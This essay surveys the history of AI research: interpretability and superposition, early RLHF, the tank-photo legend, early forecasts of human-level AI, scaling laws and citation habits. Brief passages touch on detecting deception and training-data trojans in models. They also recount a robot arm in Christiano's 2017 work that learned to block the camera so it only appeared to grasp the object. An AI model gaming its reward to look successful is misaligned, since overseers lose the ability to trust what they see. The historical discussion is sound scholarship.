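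Casper pointed out that machine learning researchers had studied the mixing of concepts across neurons since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement". In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the words "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe how language models represent words with several meanings. Olah's group mentioned entanglement only briefly in 2020, without a citation, though Casper thought the group's 2022 discussion of earlier work was much more thorough.

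Entanglement and superposition aren't quite the same. Research on entanglement has usually aimed to give each concept its own neuron, which is impossible with three concepts and two neurons. Casper has a stronger case with Arora's work, which used the same terms as the later research for much the same idea.

Some of Casper's other comparisons are looser. He called explaining a network's mechanisms very similar to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. He also wrote that detecting deception is almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model through its training data. Commenters objected that work can resemble program synthesis without reinventing it, and that deception need not produce the sharp change in behaviour that a trojan does. One argued that reframing an old idea can be valuable in itself,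 and another said that solving toy problems had often led to theories that helped with real ones. Casper replied that such work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that after six years he had seen no clear trend towards this.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, summarises the defenders' main argument that their detailed explanations give deeper insight than earlier methods did. Their best example is the induction head, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2022. A Transformer has many attention operations, called heads, which earlier researchers had mostly described one at a time. The Anthropic team explained how two kinds of head work together to continue a pattern such as ABABA. One kind marks each letter with the letter before it. The other finds a letter that followed an earlier A, which is B, and predicts B. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that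 this went beyond existing work.

Since then, the two communities have become much better at citing and working with each other. Casper and Nanda are both among the co-authors of Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Saphra is a co-author of the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which traces the subject back to Hinton's work on representations in the 1980s. It also says that sparse autoencoders, the field's main tool for separating overlapping concepts, build directly on decades of research in sparse coding. (The survey also repeats a mild form of the official history of the perceptron.)

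The field's aims have changed as well. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly useful for safety. Earlier that year, Nanda had told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as really simple and really boring but effective. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activity more important.

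Researchers are also reconsidering superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for it. He blames design faults in the image network they had studied, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret once those faults are fixed. He presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

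The evidence shows duplicated work and misplaced credit, but the claim that better reading would have made AI systems safer sooner is only a supposition. Nanda's conversion looks like the best evidence that neglecting older work did harm, since language researchers had been using probes for nearly a decade. But safety researchers already knew about probing, which Casper had listed among their community's favourite methods in 2023. They seem to have spent those years on more ambitious methods because they hoped to learn more from them. If Cammarata is right about superposition, reading more about entanglement might even have strengthened the mistaken belief that networks are hopelessly tangled.

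### Learning from human feedback before 2017

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for tasks where nobody can write a formula for the reward. People judge the agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgements, and the agent learns to do what the model predicts people will like. AI companies use RLHF to train chatbots.

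*RLNVR* (2025), a paper on a related method, repeats the usual account that Paul Christiano and colleagues pioneered RLHF by demonstrating that a system could learn human preferences from comparisons instead of ratings. This account inflates what they did first. Their paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), cites "a long line of work" on learning from human ratings or rankings, including several papers that had already used preferences. It describes its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and to much more complex behaviours, which is a narrower and reasonable claim to a first.

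One of the earlier systems they cited was TAMER, a method introduced in 2008 by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a history and guide to the subject, calls it one of the first approaches similar to modern RLHF. A person watches the agent and rates its actions as it acts. As *DQN-TAMER* (2018) explains, the agent learns to predict this feedback and takes the action most likely to earn a good response.

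Christiano's group showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which they preferred. A neural network gave each moment of a clip a reward, and softmax turned the two clips' total rewards into the predicted probability that a person would prefer each clip. If the person chose the clip with the lower total, training raised that total relative to the other. This way of predicting choices was also old. It is usually named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952, although Ernst Zermelo had used it to rank chess players in 1929.

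The two methods also treat future scores differently. Suppose one action has a predicted score of 1 with nothing to gain afterwards, while another has a score of 0 but leads to a position where the next action scores 3. TAMER takes the first, because it relies on the person to consider later consequences when giving the rating. Christiano's agent learns to take the second, because it maximises the total over time. The change from ratings to comparisons was therefore only part of the difference, and Riad Akrour and colleagues had already used comparisons, though of whole attempts at a task instead of short clips.

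Neglect of earlier work does not appear to have held back Christiano's group, who knew it. Other researchers continued that work and published Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER with a deep network, within about a year. Someone who starts with the 2017 literature could still miss useful lessons. For example, Deep TAMER matches each piece of feedback to several recent actions because people take time to react. But this delay is hardly a problem when people compare finished answers from a chatbot, and nobody has shown that forgetting TAMER made RLHF worse.

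### The tanks and the weather

Christiano's group also trained a simulated robot arm to grasp an object, but the arm learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked to the human judges as if it had succeeded. AI safety researchers often illustrate this problem with a much older story.

In the older story, the US Army trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It worked perfectly on the researchers' photographs but failed on new ones. Eventually someone noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Eliezer Yudkowsky used the story in his early writing on AI risk, and said he had never managed to find the original source.

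Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, spent years looking for the source of the story about a neural network that was trained to detect tanks in photographs but learned to detect something else. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen collects dozens of versions, which either give no source or cite another recent retelling. They place the events in the 1960s, the 1980s or the 1991 Gulf War. They also disagree about whether the network detected the clouds, the shadows, the time of day or, according to Marvin Minsky, how someone had developed the film.

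The earliest printed version in the collection is a 1992 account by the AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. They called the story a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold it in a book the same year. In *Detecting Tanks*, the programmer Jeff Kaufman describes a separate search in which he ruled out a promising dataset because the Dreyfus version predated it.

The best lead came from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he was the source of the story. About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk on a network that detected tanks. He stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to distinguish bright pictures from dim ones. Fredkin did not say that anyone had confirmed this.

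Branwen suspects that the talk was about a project at the manufacturer Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked there on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have prevented the team from answering any rumours.

The project's early studies also used a filter that ignores overall brightness. One form, the Laplacian, multiplies a dot's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of its four neighbours. If the whole picture brightens by 10, the filter adds 40 and subtracts 40, so the result stays the same. A network given the filtered pictures could not easily have learned to detect a sunny day.

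No first-hand account has appeared in about 60 years, so the story as people tell it is probably false, though nobody can rule out a similar failure in some other classified project. Branwen's explanation, that people repeated Fredkin's question until it was treated as a finding, fits the evidence well, but the link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a guess.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insect in vials of alcohol. They worked through one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Different bubbles formed in the alcohol on different days, and the classifier learned to recognise the bubbles instead of the insects. The mistake was found with a saliency map, a kind of tool Olah had wanted to distance his work from.

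In a competition to identify fish from photographs taken on fishing boats, entrants found they could predict the kind of fish from the boat. A study found that an older type of image classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. Julia Winkler and colleagues found in 2019 that a commercial skin cancer detector was more likely to call a mole malignant if a doctor had marked the skin with purple ink. But Branwen points out that this could be a sensible use of evidence, because doctors mark the moles that worry them.

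New legends can also grow out of real experiments. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a network badly, so that it learned to detect snow instead of distinguishing wolves from dogs. They wanted to test whether people would notice the problem when they saw an explanation of the network's decisions. In the popular version of the story, later writers describe the flaw as an accident.

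Branwen fears that the tank story makes people complacent, because it suggests that neural networks are toys and that their failures are easy to diagnose. That is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of it. The story has done some good. In 2017, two researchers quoted Yudkowsky's version as a reason for building a tool that shows which parts of a picture a network relies on. They used the tool to check that a modern network recognised a tank by its treads and not by the sky. Dietterich knew the story and made the mistake anyway. The practical lesson he drew was to photograph specimens in random order even when there seems to be no reason to.

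## Early predictions of human-level AI and how they are quoted

Predictions by the founders of AI have spread in much the same way as the tank story. Writers copy them from one another, usually to argue that researchers have always expected machines to match people too soon, and that today's forecasts should therefore be trusted less. Mitchell (2021) makes a careful version of this argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She describes AI as alternating between "springs" of confident prediction and heavy investment and "winters" of disappointment, and quotes optimists from 1958 onwards. One reason she gives for the mistakes is that people treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

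The historical record can justify discounting predictions of human-level AI only if the famous early predictions are quoted accurately and were typical of what researchers expected. Luke Muehlhauser examined both questions in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder. He traced many of the predictions to their original sources and concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it. The hype of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems.

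### Minsky's "three to eight years"

The most extreme of the famous predictions comes from a *Life* magazine article about Shakey, the mobile robot built by Rosen's group at SRI. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Darrach added that other researchers thought this timetable might be wishful, and that a common answer was "give us 15 years".

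Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". His denial alone would be weak evidence, since people often disown embarrassing quotations. But Bertram Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at SRI, also said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach describes watching the robot roll down a corridor, inspect several rooms and push a ramp into place. Raphael said the group never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because it was changing computers throughout his visit.

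Darrach made other errors that are easy to check. He misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel around the moon for months without a signal from Earth, but by one historian's account it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

Minsky later said that he had agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who expected an intelligent machine in "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could trace McCarthy's use of such a range back only to 1977, and Minsky's endorsement of it to 1981. But McCarthy was using one by April 1972, when he told the British AI researcher Donald Michie that the goal might take five hundred years or only five. The earlier date makes Minsky's recollection a little more plausible, but it doesn't establish what he believed in 1970, and the quotation is too doubtful to count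 as a forecast.

The quotation circulates anyway. *This week in The History of AI*, an online calendar, calls it Minsky's "bold claim" and renames the robot "Shakey the Dog". American Heritage (2001) also attributes to Minsky the claim that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". This looks like a garbled version of another line in Darrach's article, that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Even Muehlhauser's transcription slightly misquotes Darrach, saying the machine would be "able to" educate itself rather than "begin to" do so.

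### Simon's "twenty years"

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, made the often-quoted prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. In the next sentence, which people seldom quote, he added that, economically, people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in certain jobs, including some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

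Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up by doing a task. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or clean two rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The machine is better at both, but it gives up five reports for each room it cleans, while the person gives up only one. They therefore get more done if the person cleans and the machine writes.

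Muehlhauser takes the passage as a sign that Simon may not have meant human-level AI. This seems too generous, because comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines are better at everything. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do was as strong as it sounds, and it was wrong. But the context does show that he didn't expect machines to have taken everybody's job by 1980. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment, and he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the bomb.

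The essay's economic predictions were much more accurate than its technical one. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that they "hold up remarkably well". The famous sentence gives a fair impression of Simon's forecasting of AI, but a reader who knows only that sentence will underestimate him as a forecaster overall.

American Heritage also misdates Simon's prediction, placing it around 1967 with a deadline of 1985. Simon made the prediction in 1960 and gave it twenty years, so the deadline was 1980. The later deadline may come from a 1965 book in which Simon reprinted the essay, or from the essay itself, which was about business in 1985. Anyone who compiles predictions from articles like the one in American Heritage will record some of them several years late.

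### Optimism on the record

Even with these corrections, early researchers published many overoptimistic predictions. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Critics would accept music written by a computer as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes long extracts from the talk.

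The chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996, a program settled the Robbins problem, an algebra question from the 1930s, but AI did not produce a proof that specialists widely considered historic until 2026.

In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the deadline fell in the 1990s. The prediction was wrong, but much less absurd than the one in *Life*.

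The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the most precise forecasts and revised them publicly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between about 1972 and 1989. The estimate assumed that somebody would build one within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good also expected such machines to design better ones, so he was predicting far more than human-level AI.

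Most early publications in the field, however, gave no timetable. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject. At a discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, later a harsh critic of speech recognition, to be more optimistic. Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read print faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

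Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is harder to classify. Muehlhauser counts him as a sceptic because he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But Mitchell quotes him in 1961 as confidently expecting, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame". Neither quotation alone is a good guide to what he believed, because in 1961 he may have had a capable moving machine in mind rather than a general intelligence, or he may have changed his mind by 1963.

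Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the field in the 1960s and mostly talked to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

### What researchers said when somebody asked them

Surveys reduce the bias toward people who like to make predictions. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the earliest known one, a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered the question about intelligence at adult human level, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. (Rounding makes the total 101%.) About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of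 the others called it substantial.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie says little about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. He gives the results only as a graph, which later writers have read differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the results as 0%, 1%, 17%, 19% and 25%. These figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If they are percentages, they suggest that 18% of the researchers expected human-level AI within 20 years. If they are numbers of people, the share is 29%, close to the figure above.

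The median answer in the poll was 50 years, or 2022. That was too early if human-level AI has to do everything an adult can do, but the error is much smaller than the one in the *Life* quotation. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that the poll has 63 answers, while the main collection of published forecasts has only eleven others from before 1980. If those eleven were more optimistic, they were unusual among early forecasts.

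Later surveys are even harder to reconcile with constant hype. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% of those who voted said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In their own survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, the median estimate for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. They defined this as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. But only 31% of the people they invited answered, and many had come to conferences on general AI, which attract believers.

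Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 and again in 2022. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their median forecasts for 32 specific abilities with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 respondents looked well balanced, with six abilities arriving earlier than they forecast and six later. The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine abilities had arrived, all earlier than forecast, and some before the survey took place. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed and had five abilities that respondents had predicted were four to ten years away.

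The forecasters' worst errors were about mathematics. In 2016 the median forecast for when AI would prove theorems good enough for top journals was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. AI had done it by May 2026. Anyone who expected it to take longer than forecast, because Simon's and Minsky's predictions had been too early, would have been even more wrong.

Alexander suspects that many respondents choose an interval that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. The median forecast moved three years later in the six years between the two surveys, halfway between not moving at all and staying the same number of years away. The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2016 Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138.

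The record is therefore a reason to distrust anyone's exact date for human-level AI, but not to assume that predictions are generally too optimistic. Mitchell's reasons for expecting AI to be hard could still be right, and critics should test them against what current systems can do rather than against quotations from the 1960s.

### How a wrong "first" enters a forecast

Forecasters also use history to estimate how long ideas take to become useful, and a mistake about who had an idea first can change the estimate. Deep networks trained with backpropagation won over researchers in both speech and image recognition in 2012. If that year marks backpropagation's wide success, the wait was 26 years from the 1986 paper or 42 years from Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis.

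Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI needs one more idea of this importance, that somebody has just published it, and that it has the same chance of taking off every year. The chance that it takes off within ten years is 32% if the average wait is 26 years, and 21% if the average wait is 42 years. A single case cannot establish an average, but people do argue from single cases, and often from this one.

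The 42-year wait is better for measuring how long an idea can be in print before it has much effect, and the 26-year wait for measuring how long computers, data and supporting techniques take to catch up once researchers in the field know the idea. The 16-year difference is mostly due to a failure of communication rather than a wait for faster computers.

The difference does not matter to a forecaster who extends a trend in computing power or error rates from 2012 onwards, because that calculation doesn't use the date of invention. It may not matter much in a large sample either. If the delays for five ideas were 10, 15, 20, 26 and 60 years, replacing 26 with 42 would raise the mean from 26 to 29 and leave the median at 20.

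But these errors do not cancel out as the sample grows. Finding a forgotten precursor can only move an invention's date earlier, so uncorrected lists tend to make waits look too short. Historians also search hardest for the precursors of famous successes. Forgotten ideas that have not yet succeeded are missing from the lists.

### Scaling laws before 2020

A scaling law is a formula for how regularly a system's errors fall as it gets more data or computation. Forecasters rely on these laws heavily, and many accounts begin with a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. But Corinna Cortes and four colleagues at Bell Laboratories had proposed a formula of this kind in 1993. (One of them was Sara Solla, who later answered Grossberg's letters about the Nobel Prize.) They wanted to predict how well a classifier would do on a large set of examples without the expense of training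 it on all of them. In their formula, the error on new examples is

error = a + b/n^α,

where n is the number of training examples, a is a floor that more data cannot lower, and b and α depend on the classifier and the task.

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of cases wrong after training on 1,000 examples, 6% after 4,000 and 4% after 16,000. The improvement halves each time the data quadruples, from four points to two, which fits a floor of 2% and an α of 0.5. The next quadrupling, to 64,000 examples, should bring the error down to 3%. If a rival design's early results suggest a floor of 1%, developers can choose that design before paying for the full training.

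In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found regular curves of this type in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Better designs usually lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Kaplan's group, which cited this work, then measured how a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, depends on model size and the amounts of data and computation. With enough data, the loss was proportional to the model's size raised to the power −0.076, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 16% lower. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

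Cortes and colleagues were the first of the three groups to use such curves to predict a neural network's performance, though theorists had already derived similar ones. Hestness and colleagues showed how widely the pattern held in deep learning. Kaplan and colleagues have a good claim to the first broad account of how language models improve with size and computation, and to much of the influence. The claim that scaling laws date from 2020 is an inflated first, but so is the claim that Cortes discovered them in 1993 if readers take it to cover everything in the 2020 paper.

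A forecaster who knew only the 1993 paper could have expected networks to improve predictably with more data on a given task. The forecaster could not have learned from it that predicting text would lead to general abilities, or how much data and computation people would eventually buy. The 2017 results were much more informative, because they gave good grounds to expect that language models would keep improving with scale. Three years later, OpenAI released GPT-3, the large model that convinced many people of this.

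Even then, the forecaster would have had to guess what a model with a lower loss could do, because the curves predict a model's error on text, not its ability to write an essay or a proof. The later paper's precise advice also held up less well than the older, general regularity. Kaplan's group advised using most of any extra computation for larger models, but researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

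### Which cases get into the data

AI Impacts examined dozens of technological trends and reported in 2020 that it had found ten events that each produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. It started largely from suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, so its findings are good evidence that large jumps happen, but not of how often they happen.

Overlooking a predecessor can also make progress look like a sudden jump that never happened. A researcher who relied on Kurzweil's account of reading machines would record a leap in 1974 from reading one or two typefaces to reading any typeface. Including the earlier machines that read hundreds of typefaces makes the change look much more gradual.

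Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a widely used dataset of notable AI models. A model can qualify if it improved on the best previous result, has more than 1,000 citations, is historically important or has many users. The citation rule favors work by researchers who are already well known (the Matthew effect), and a model can be judged historically important only if somebody noticed it. The dataset is therefore likely to omit obscure forerunners.

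This does little harm to the dataset's main use, measuring how fast the computation used in training has grown. Before about 2010 it doubled roughly every 20 months, so a machine dated four years too early, as the perceptron could easily be, would look about five times as advanced for its time. That error is small in a series that covers many factors of ten, but it would matter much more to someone measuring the delay between one invention and the next.

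Collections of forecasts have similar gaps. Muehlhauser sorted one set of 65 published predictions of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three sources: early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the set worked with an institute co-founded by one of those futurists, so they probably collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser's counts add up to 75 instead of 65, probably because the 29 he gives for "other" is a misprint for 19, which would make both the total and the percentage right.

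### Who has forecast well

The journalist Dylan Matthews was among those who discounted warnings about AI in 2015, partly because few mainstream institutions shared them. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he admits this was a mistake. He praises Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose late-2024 predictions about AI in 2025 were very accurate, except that they mostly underestimated companies' revenue. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. Matthews says the actual figure was on track to reach $650 to $700 billion.

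These results are impressive, and the errors Matthews reports were mostly on the low side. But he chose the forecasters after seeing how they had done, and he works for the successor to the Open Philanthropy Project, which has long taken AI risk seriously. He also acknowledges that the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, made some predictions that went badly wrong. Several of the futurists in Muehlhauser's set belonged to the same circles. Forecasting one or two years ahead is also easier than guessing decades ahead, as Simon and Good did.

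In a companion study of timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) made his own forecast, confidently predicting no high-level machine intelligence within ten years. He meant a machine that could match a typical worker in 95% of occupations, many of them physical, and by that definition he was right. His 70% range for its arrival was 10 to 120 years, which was honest but so wide that it will be hard to prove wrong.

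Mitchell's list of optimists includes a bolder forecast by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In 2008 he predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. In 2021 Mitchell could reasonably present this as another example of the field's confidence. By the end of 2026, AI was proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and whether Legg was right depends largely on how much physical work "human level" includes.

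## How citation, publicity and prizes shaped these cases

The nine cases went wrong for different reasons, and correcting them took from a few days to several decades. The table lists one disputed claim from each case. The times are approximate because somebody may have published an earlier correction that few people noticed.

| Claim | What was wrong with it | Main cause | Who corrected it, and how long it took |
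|---|---|---|---|
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams invented backpropagation in 1986 | Linnainmaa had the general method in 1970, and Werbos had proposed it for neural networks | Ignorance of work in other fields | Olazaran for Werbos, 5 years; Griewank for Linnainmaa, 26 years |
| Minsky and Papert's 1969 book ended neural network research | Two of the three largest American projects had stopped by about 1966 | The winners' official history | Olazaran, 22 years after the book |
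| Hopfield invented the associative memory network in 1982 | Amari and Nakano had published similar networks in 1972 | Separate disciplines, then a prize | Critics of the Nobel Prize, within weeks of it but 42 years after Hopfield's paper |
| "The first kind of Transformer" dates from 1991 | The 1991 design had no softmax and lacked other parts of the 2017 one | A claimant writing the history | Schmidhuber qualified it in the same sentence; Maier replied the same month |
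| Kurzweil's company invented text-to-speech synthesis | Others had a complete English system by 1968 | Company publicity | Cooper and colleagues had described the earlier work 15 years before Kurzweil's book |
| Microsoft's system matched people at conversational speech in 2016 | More careful transcribers did better | Company publicity | IBM, a competitor, within a year |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems in 2025 | It had found published solutions | An executive's post | Bloom, within days |
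| Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples in 2013 | Others had studied attacks on spam filters in 2004 | Separate research communities | Biggio and Roli, 4 years |
| Minsky predicted human-level AI within three to eight years in 1970 | The quotation is unreliable | The press | Minsky at the time; Muehlhauser, 46 years |

How quickly an error was corrected depended largely on whether somebody had a reason to check. IBM had a competing speech recogniser and Bloom ran the list that Weil had misread, so both could answer quickly. Hardly anyone had a reason to look for a Finnish thesis on rounding errors, and Linnainmaa was not promoting it. The table probably makes errors look easier to correct than they are, because it can't include errors that nobody has noticed.

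Honest rediscovery and advertising leave different evidence. If, as Hinton says, Rumelhart's group did not know the history, they could not have cited Linnainmaa in 1986, though more reading might have prevented the omission. In the advertising cases, the company's own documents often contain the limiting facts. DeepMind put the exceptions to its matrix multiplication record in a footnote, and IBM mentions older speech recognisers on the same page where it calls the Shoebox the first. Both companies already knew these facts and only had to put them where most people would read them.

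Researchers who rediscover an idea can end up doing something closer to advertising if they learn of the earlier work and still present the idea as new. Schmidhuber accuses Hinton of roughly this, but Hinton says he never claimed to have invented backpropagation.

Prizes had mixed effects. The 2024 Nobel Prize gave Hopfield's predecessors little credit, but it also prompted public objections on their behalf.

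### The age of cited work

AI researchers cite recent work more than most scientists do. In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) sampled 1% of the papers from 1980 to 2023 in each of 20 fields, with at least 30,000 papers per field. The average reference was 9.4 years old in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language), 9.6 in machine learning, 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history. NLP papers cited more and more old work from 1990 until 2015. Wahle and colleagues calculate that this tendency has since fallen 12.8% from its peak, compared with 5.5% in machine learning and 2.2% on average across the 20 fields.

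Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, studied about 300,000 papers posted online between 2013 and 2022 and found a much steeper fall in the age of NLP references. The average went from 10.9 years to about 6, while in one branch of mathematics it rose from 14.9 to 17.2. They attribute the fall to the pace of AI research, which quickly makes older knowledge obsolete.

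Growth alone could produce much of this. If researchers picked references at random from everything their field had published in the past 20 years, the average reference would be 10.5 years old in a field that published the same number of papers every year. In a field whose output doubled every year, half of the available papers would be one year old, a quarter would be two years old, and so on, so the average would be about two years. NLP submissions in Nguyen and Eger's data grew about 32-fold over the period, doubling roughly every two years.

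Wahle and colleagues report that the decline remains after they adjust for growth. But they divide the average age by the logarithm of the number of papers, which makes a growing field's references look even younger instead of compensating for the growth. Their result therefore does not rule out Nguyen and Eger's explanation.

Neither study shows that researchers overlooked anything relevant. Wahle and colleagues acknowledge that showing this would require experts to judge individual papers. The recent fall also came too late to explain the omissions of the 1980s, when Hopfield and Rumelhart's group missed work less than 20 years old because it was in other fields.

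### References copied unread

A long reference list doesn't prove that the authors read what is on it. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* estimated from misprints that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it. They studied the 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. The 196 misprinted citations contained only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. The obvious explanation is that people copied the reference from one another.

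If the 45 people who made a new mistake had all read the original, and the other 151 had copied, the share of readers would be 45/196, or 23%. Some people make new mistakes while copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this and got 17 to 22%, depending on its assumptions. They defined reading loosely, to include consulting the original or a trusted database to write the reference.

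They put the chance of repeating somebody's misprint by accident at 1 in 10,000, which is much too low because a four-digit page number can have only 36 different single-digit errors. Even so, coincidence could hardly explain the same error appearing 78 times. People can also copy a reference and still read the paper. The exact figure of 20% is therefore doubtful, but copying was clearly widespread.

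Simkin and Roychowdhury's later *Theory of citing* (2011) compares other estimates of the share of copied citations, which range from 23% to 86%, though the higher figure comes from only seven papers. One of the earlier teams apparently did not know of another's work, so its finding seems to have been an independent rediscovery.

Authors copy claims about old papers as well as references to them. *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023), a long review that goes back to many classic papers, points out that Rosenblatt's network of 1,000 neurons had been reported as a single neuron, probably because people relied on second-hand accounts. The same passage calls Rosenblatt's network the first artificial neural network, although Minsky and Edmonds had built one in 1951.

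### The extra citations of industry papers

Company papers get many more citations than academic ones, but estimates of the gap vary. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) reports that AI papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as others. In *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021), industry papers averaged 23 citations and academic papers 10. The largest gap is in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), which covers about 230,000 papers. Company papers published after 2012 averaged 83.6 citations, almost five times the academic average. Most papers in every group had fewer than ten citations, so a small number of highly cited papers must account for much of the difference.

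*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. The median, which is less sensitive than the mean to a few famous papers, was 86 citations for papers with industry funding, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for those that named no funder, but the overall correlation between type of funding and citations was weak, at 0.133. The paper also describes industry-funded research as insular because it cites other industry-funded papers more than average, but by the paper's own figures, each of the other two groups favours papers from its own group even more.

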